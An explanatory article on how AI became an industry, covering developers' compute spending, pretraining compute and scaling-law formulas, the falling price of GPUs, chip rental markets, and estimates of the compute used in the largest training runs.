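# The industrialisation of AI and its drivers in compute, data, algorithms, demand and research

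## What it means for AI to be industrialised, and how its growth is measured

The industrialisation of artificial intelligence (AI) is its change, since about 2010, from the work of small research groups into an industry with large data centres, suppliers and paying customers. These data centres are buildings full of specialised chips, most of which run neural networks. A neural network is a program made of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the program's output is useful. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from text.

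People use the word "industrialised" loosely, but we can check whether it applies to an activity by asking five questions. Does the activity need heavy fixed capital, meaning equipment that someone must pay for long before it brings in any money? Do separate firms and specialists each do one part of the work? Are the inputs standard, so that one batch can replace another? Can a producer calculate the output from the inputs before starting? Does a unit of output get cheaper over time?

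### From two graphics cards to a rented fleet

In 2012 AI was not yet industrialised in most respects. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won the field's main contest that year by a wide margin. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a consumer product for video games, and training took five to six days. The cards' memory and the time the researchers were willing to spend on training limited the network's size. They tested its design by removing a layer, which made the results worse. They were also early in expecting that faster chips alone would improve results.

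Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, illustrates the scale of a leading AI developer in late 2026. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of the year. In the same six months it spent $8.9 billion on compute, the calculation that its chips perform, according to share-sale documents reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This was nearly three times its spending on personnel. Its contracts for future chips came to about $800 billion.

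Much of this capital belongs to other firms, which creates a division of labour. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Other companies house the chips and rent them out, and developers like Anthropic train models on them. The chips are interchangeable enough for analysts to add up different makes in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

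Unit costs have fallen too. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing speed each year since 2023. The cost of a leading training run has still risen 3.5-fold a year, because the amount of computing developers buy has grown faster than its price has fallen.

Anthropic still resembles a laboratory in how it spends its compute budget. Downing reports that less than a third of its compute bill went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. A car maker, by contrast, uses most of its assembly lines to make cars for sale rather than prototypes.

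### The move out of the universities

Universities could not keep up once the work needed this much equipment. In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the early part of the shift to industry. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from Thompson's institute, MIT IDE, describes how companies had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

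Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%, and universities working alone produced one. The older count, which gave industry a higher share, covers only the biggest models. The newer one draws on a hand-picked list that also includes models for their historical significance or citations, so industry's lower share does not mean that universities have recovered.

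The move has made the field harder to measure. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their largest models have or how much data those models were trained on. Many figures for recent models are therefore outsiders' estimates.

### The loop that pays for it

AI developers buy chips with money from paying users and from investors who expect more such users. With more chips, developers can do larger training runs and more experiments, which produce better models, and better models bring in more paying users.

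Demand for two of Anthropic's products, Claude Code and Cowork, took the company by surprise in 2026, and it signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced $110 billion of new investment in February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), where it explained that meeting demand takes compute, distribution and capital. Amazon provided $50 billion of this and Nvidia $30 billion. Both also supply OpenAI with computing, so some of their investment probably returns to them as sales.

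The parts of the loop change at different speeds. Demand can jump within months, but a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so someone has to commit the money before knowing whether the customers will come. Revenue alone does not cover the investment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore proposes a share sale that would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before costs at the stated price range.

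The link from better models to more paying users is the hardest to forecast, because higher test scores don't necessarily lead to more sales. Adding chips improves models much more predictably, and researchers have described that relationship with formulas.

### Counting the work

The computation used to train an AI model is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet were each rated at about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, so six days of training cannot have used much more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest known training run by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, over 300 million times as many.

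Language models use compute at several stages. In pretraining, a model processes a huge body of text split into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the program adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

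For pretraining, a short rule gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting the operations in a transformer, the network design that language models commonly use. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. This takes about twice as many operations, another 4N.

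Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule, its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and might sustain 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training would take about 47 years on one chip, or about 17 days on a thousand.

The rule ignores the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which is small for short passages and grows with their length. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must count only the active ones. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model must generate its attempts, at about 2N operations per token, before it can be trained on them.

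Even so, outsiders rely heavily on the rule to measure secretive companies. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI estimates the compute used in an undisclosed training run either from the type of hardware and how long the developer used it, or by counting operations from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, it infers the compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method is the weakest, and using its estimates to show that compute raises scores is partly circular.

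### The scaling law

The usual measure of how much a model improves with more training computation is its pretraining loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow, some of them holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

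L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of it that no model can remove, because the next word in a text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

The constants first published fitted the data poorly, and some were far off, including B at 411 and β at 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the curve, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted exponents are accurate to about 0.02 either way, but B is uncertain by more than half its value.

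The formula gives the best model size N and number of training tokens D for a compute budget C. With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the best split is the one where a further 1% of either would lower the loss equally. Hoffmann and colleagues found by several methods that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. That is 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. The constants first published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones give about 20. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in budget to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data.

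The two groups' results differ partly because Kaplan's group judged short training runs from the middle of long ones, where the program is still making large adjustments and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan's group left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's included them.

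Hoffmann's group tested its advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times larger. The loss figures below are the corrected formula's predictions for both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
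| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher was short of data, so 1% more tokens would have helped it almost three times as much as 1% more parameters. The table also shows how little we can infer about a model's ability from its loss. A drop in loss of about 0.03 accompanied a gain of 7.6 percentage points on the exam, which no one could have predicted from the formula. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, since Chinchilla was trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. This was also a single comparison, because training at this scale was too expensive to repeat.

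Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, so a model half the size needs roughly half the compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers who expect many users therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio also depends on data quality, and better text seems to require fewer tokens.

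The law covers only pretraining. This limit matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem before answering. Since these reasoning models began to be released in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

### The arithmetic of growth

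Sources quote growth in several forms that mean the same thing. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute for training leading language models at 5× a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so that is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. To get the doubling time, divide the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 5, which gives 0.43 of a year, or 5.2 months. The same steps convert any other rate:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
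|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for leading training runs | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 98× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7× |

Small errors in a yearly growth rate compound into large ones. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× around the 5× yearly rate, which over five years means total growth of between about 1,000× and 7,800×.

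An annual growth rate can also be calculated from the total increase between two models. Grok 4 came out nearly 13 years after AlexNet and used about 8.5 orders of magnitude more compute. That is about 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.6× annual growth, close to the 4.4× a year that Epoch AI finds across a much larger set of models since 2010.

When a quantity is the product of several drivers, their growth factors multiply. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. If spending grows 3.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much, compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2× a year, which roughly matches the measured 5×. Adding the percentage increases, 250% and 49%, would give only about 4×.

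The logarithms of the drivers' growth rates add up to the logarithm of total growth, so an analyst can use them to calculate how much each driver contributed. Here spending accounts for 76% and cheaper computing for 24%. Epoch AI uses this method to divide up the growth of training compute. Among 22 models with usable data, the share of their chips' rated speed that developers used grew by only 1.1× a year, which accounted for about 7% of the total growth in training compute.

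Better methods let a developer in 2026 reach a given loss with far less compute than a developer in 2020 needed, so a raw count of FLOP understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency since a chosen reference date. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third within a year, while the physical compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The threefold gain is only an example, and real estimates vary widely. The calculation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a very large one, which researchers have to test for each method.

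## How the price of computation has fallen

Cheaper computing accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in leading training runs. The price of computation was falling long before AI companies could benefit, and the current pace is not historically unusual.

### From clerks to graphics chips

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the speed and cost of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person working with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

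Nearly all of that fall came after 1945. Before the Second World War, the best machines were ten to 100 times as fast as a clerk. Engineers then replaced gears with relays, vacuum tubes and eventually transistors. The amount of computation a dollar bought grew by a factor of about 1.45 a year between 1945 and 1980, and about 1.9 a year after that. The figures for early machines are rough, and some estimates differ threefold, but this is small compared with a total fall by a factor of trillions.

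Nordhaus had to combine several speed tests because no single test suits both an adding machine and a PC. To check whether this had distorted the results, a colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in the combined series.

Moore's law, which people often use to explain the fall in prices, describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors per square inch had doubled every year, and a decade later he forecast slower growth. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a doubling about every two years. The price of computation also depends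 on how designers use the transistors and what the chips sell for. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 GPUs common in AI research it doubled every 2.07 years, but the difference could be due to chance or to laboratories having started to buy better chips.

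Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, looked only at the 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Price-performance rose 41% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a short format common in AI. They could not find reliable prices for about a third of the chips.

| Period | Hardware | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
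|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Computers | 1.45× | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | Computers | 1.9× | 1.1 years |
| 2006–2021 | GPUs of all kinds | 1.33× | 2.5 years |
| 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 1.41× | 2.0 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

These rates are only roughly comparable. Nordhaus included running costs and measured how fast machines did set tasks, while the later studies divide a chip's rated top speed by its purchase price. Even so, AI chips seem to be getting cheaper about as fast as computers did between 1945 and 1980, and more slowly than computers did in the decades after.

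### Why the gain comes in steps

The 1.49× in the last row is Epoch AI's current estimate. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell widely count for more. The 90% interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, because the series has only 12 quarters. Between the first quarter and the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year, so the 49% depends somewhat on how one fits the line.

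Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year. A chip's speed is fixed once it is on sale, so it becomes better value only if the seller cuts its price, and Nvidia had little reason to do this while it could sell every chip it made. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025. The GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, gives about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the 2025 price, and the later GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to about 79% at the end of 2025. Once nearly all buyers have switched to Blackwell, the average can rise much further only when another generation arrives.

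A comparison over a longer period averages out the jumps between chip generations. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance for the same money. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

Some of the price of computation is profit. Google's TPU v6e chip gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an Nvidia H100, partly because Google designs it in-house and pays its manufacturing partners a smaller margin than Nvidia charges. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper without any advance in engineering, though the price reduction from eliminating Nvidia's margin would be one-off.

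### Where the gain comes from

Smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more circuits on the same area of silicon, and each one uses less energy. Manufacturers can repeat this gain with each new process, but faster chips now also cost more. In the late twentieth century, new processors got faster without comparable increases in price or power, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose about 15% a year. These GPUs are also nearly as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon into one chip, which makes each chip faster, but the buyer pays for more silicon.

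Specialised circuits have produced a larger gain, but most of it cannot be repeated. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies two 4×4 grids and adds a third in a single tick, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together with circuits for 16-bit numbers, they made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Nvidia has since enlarged the Tensor Cores, partly by removing circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, but its B300 chip has few of those circuits left to remove.

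Chips compute faster with numbers that have fewer bits (binary digits), because such numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. At the rates found in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a tenfold fall in price would take 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, ten years for 16-bit, and five years for 16-bit arithmetic on circuits that multiply and add in one step.

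Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has presented a 1,000-fold gain in chip speed between 2016 and 2024. The figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100, at 19 trillion operations a second, with 4-bit arithmetic on a Blackwell chip, at 20,000 trillion. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two, but only works if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The remaining gain of about 130-fold is still 1.8× a year, though per chip and not per dollar.

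Designers cannot keep shortening the numbers, because a 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Its 49% figure therefore leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. A developer who can move a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets up to another doubling.

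Memory speed has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle if the numbers arrive too slowly. Nvidia's switch in 2016 to high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the processor, more than doubled the top transfer rate from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second, and newer versions keep raising it. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that over the whole period memory bandwidth grew only 23% a year, while 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 62%. Bandwidth per dollar rose just 8% a year, so it took about nine years to double.

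Rated speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The larger figure reflects memory and the links between chips.

The energy needed for each operation has also fallen quickly. Nvidia's best data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, but speed grew so much faster that 16-bit operations per unit of energy rose 55% a year. Smaller transistors can continue this trend, but the gains from Tensor Cores and shorter numbers will be hard to repeat. Energy use greatly affects the cost of running a chip, though it has little effect on the chip's price.

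### What a chip costs to buy, own and rent

Discussions of computing costs often mix up different prices. The estimates above and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) use the purchase price per FLOP/s, which leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. An older Epoch AI method divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so its figure also includes the connections between the chips.

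The full cost of ownership adds the server, network, building, power, staff and interest to the price of the chip, and spreads the total over the hours the chip does useful work. An H100 that costs $28,000 and lasts five years costs 64 cents an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at its full 700 watts adds seven cents an hour for electricity. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, quotes a full cost of $2.60 to $2.90 an hour for a GPU in use 80–90% of the time. If that is about right for an H100, the chip itself makes up around a quarter of the cost. The size of the building and its power equipment depends mostly on how many watts the chips draw, so energy efficiency affects much of the rest.

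The hourly rent depends on supply and demand as well as cost. It fell for years as better chips arrived, by about 30% a year according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to records in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that GPU rents then rose, from $1.70 an hour for a typical one-year H100 contract in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Demand for coding agents and open models had used up the spare capacity, and memory shortages had pushed up server prices, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. Most people in the market had expected rents to fall, because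 Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

The measured price depends on the index. The SemiAnalysis composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March while contract prices climbed, probably because it gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, which seldom change their on-demand prices even when they have sold out. In mid-October, H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

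Rents for newer chips rose even faster. Tunguz reports that the short-term rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in March and April 2026. At $4.95, it cost $1.80 an hour more than an H200, a chip from the previous generation. A B200 is rated at a little over twice the speed of an H200, so computation was still cheaper on the newer chip.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), a wider survey that tracks advertised rates from 75 providers, shows a similar pattern. The median rate for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise may come from more powerful chips joining the newest group.

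Todd suggests that rents could go much higher, because customers will pay up to what a chip's work is worth to them. He estimates that an H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. If AI workers became as good as human office staff, who cost about $50 an hour in the United States, a rent of $2 an hour would be very low. This is speculative, but it explains how rents can rise even as chips improve.

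### Does making more chips make them cheaper?

The growth rates so far relate price to time, as Moore's law does for transistors. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly manufacturers learn from experience.

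The two rules give the same forecast as long as output grows at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, which is 1.32 doublings. If that continues for long enough, cumulative output grows at the same rate. The price of computing speed falls by a third each year (1/1.49 ≈ 0.67), which is a 26% fall per doubling of cumulative output and puts b at about 0.44. It is impossible to tell from these data alone whether time or output caused the fall.

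Wright's law and a Moore-type law give different predictions when the growth rate of output changes. If cumulative output began growing 5× a year, price-performance would double every year under Wright's law but keep growing 1.49× a year under a Moore-type law. If sales stopped growing, cumulative output would take longer and longer to double, so progress would slow under Wright's law but continue at the same rate under a Moore-type law.

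The chip boom of 2023 was a rough test of Wright's law. Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold that year, which should have more than doubled price-performance with the same b, but price-performance barely changed. The law could still hold, because it concerns the cost of making something, and Nvidia could charge far more than its costs during the shortage. What manufacturers learn from one generation of chips may also help only with the next.

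Mechanical calculators also fit the law poorly. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 of them by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, nearly seven doublings. But the typical cost of a computation fell by only a little over a third between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. Neither case gives much reason to expect that buying more AI chips will by itself make their price fall faster.

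### What $1 billion of chips buys

With $1 billion to spend on chips alone, in constant dollars, a company could have bought about 33,000 H100s in 2023 at $30,000 each. If computing speed per dollar grows 1.49× a year, the same budget would buy 1.49³ = 3.3 times as much speed in 2026 and 1.49⁷ = 16.3 times as much in 2030. The last column gives the time these chips would need to repeat the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if they sustained 40% of their rated speed.

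| Year | H100-equivalents for $1 billion | Range at 1.36× to 1.66× a year | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33,000 | – | 430 days |
| 2026 | 110,000 | 84,000 to 152,000 | 130 days |
| 2030 | 540,000 | 290,000 to 1.2 million | 27 days |

Buyers get what the current generation of chips offers, which may be well above or below this smooth curve. The lower half of the range seems more likely for 2030, because the 49% comes from a period that ended just as Blackwell had taken over most spending, and because chip designers have already used up much of the gain from matrix circuits. If price-performance went back after 2026 to doubling every 2.46 years, as it did for GPUs between 2006 and 2021, $1 billion would buy about 340,000 H100-equivalents in 2030, a little under two-thirds of the central figure.

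## How training runs grew faster than chips improved

Each year, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing speed, while the largest training runs use about five times as much compute. Developers make up the difference by using more chips and running them for longer.

### The trend since 2012

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the computation behind well-known AI results since AlexNet. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The largest run they examined trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and by their estimate used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

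Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law. It then doubled about every six months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The third era began in late 2015, when companies started to train a few models 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. Compute within that group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

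Epoch AI still maintains the database that began with this report. These are Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest runs:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GNMT (translation) | Google | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaStar (video game) | DeepMind | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
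| GPT-3 (language) | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (language) | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (language, images) | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (language, images) | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (language, images, speech) | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The growth came in bursts. Between AlexNet and GNMT, training compute doubled every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate in *AI and Compute*. The record for a single training run then rose by only about two-thirds in three years, before companies trained several much larger models in late 2019.

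The table omits AlphaGo Zero because estimates of its training compute depend on whether they include the computation used to generate the games it played against itself. Generating those games took far more computation than learning from them, which probably explains why Epoch AI's current estimate differs from the 2018 one. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's.

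Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold. This estimate comes from a trend line through models that were among the five largest when they came out. The compute used to train the single largest model grew more slowly, by about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

### Estimating a run from the outside

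Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives worked examples of the two main ways to estimate undisclosed compute, from the hardware and from the number of operations. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of a 2020 model that generated pictures, took about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. A V100 is rated at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically achieve only 30–50% of the rated speed, a share known as utilisation. Assuming 30%, the calculation is:

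2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows a model's design and data, because this avoids guessing the utilisation. The first transformer, from 2017, needed about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process a token, and three times as much to train on it. Google trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, which comes to 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

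If a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that would normally produce the model's score. A developer with better methods gets a higher score from the same compute, so this approach can overestimate the compute used. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing models with similarly efficient methods.

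Epoch AI grades its records by how far off they could be. It expects nine in ten "confident" records to be within a factor of three of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. It grades GPT-4 as speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from about as much as Gopher used to more than Grok 4 used. The grade reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may be more accurate than the grade suggests.

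Such errors matter a lot in comparisons between two rival models, but much less for the long-run trend. Compute grew by nine orders of magnitude between AlexNet and Grok 4, or 5.1× a year. If the true figure for Grok 4 were three times higher or lower, the growth rate would be 5.6× or 4.7×. A bias that grew over time would distort the trend more, and such a bias is possible because developers have become more secretive.

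### The factors in a run

The hardware method also shows how a developer can make a run larger:

compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

A developer could run 100,000 H100s, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run would use 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a training run on about 3.7 million newer GPUs, which would draw ten gigawatts and have a combined speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows 5× a year, a run of that size would arrive in 2028, but it might not be efficient with present technology. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model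 Training* estimates that in three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating.

Grok 4 is still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, but probably no longer the largest overall. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation 100,000 of them would overtake Grok 4's total compute after 58 days. Outsiders don't know how long the run lasted, so they can only guess at its compute. Another candidate for the largest run is Grok 5, which was already in training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according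 to a SpaceX share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026).

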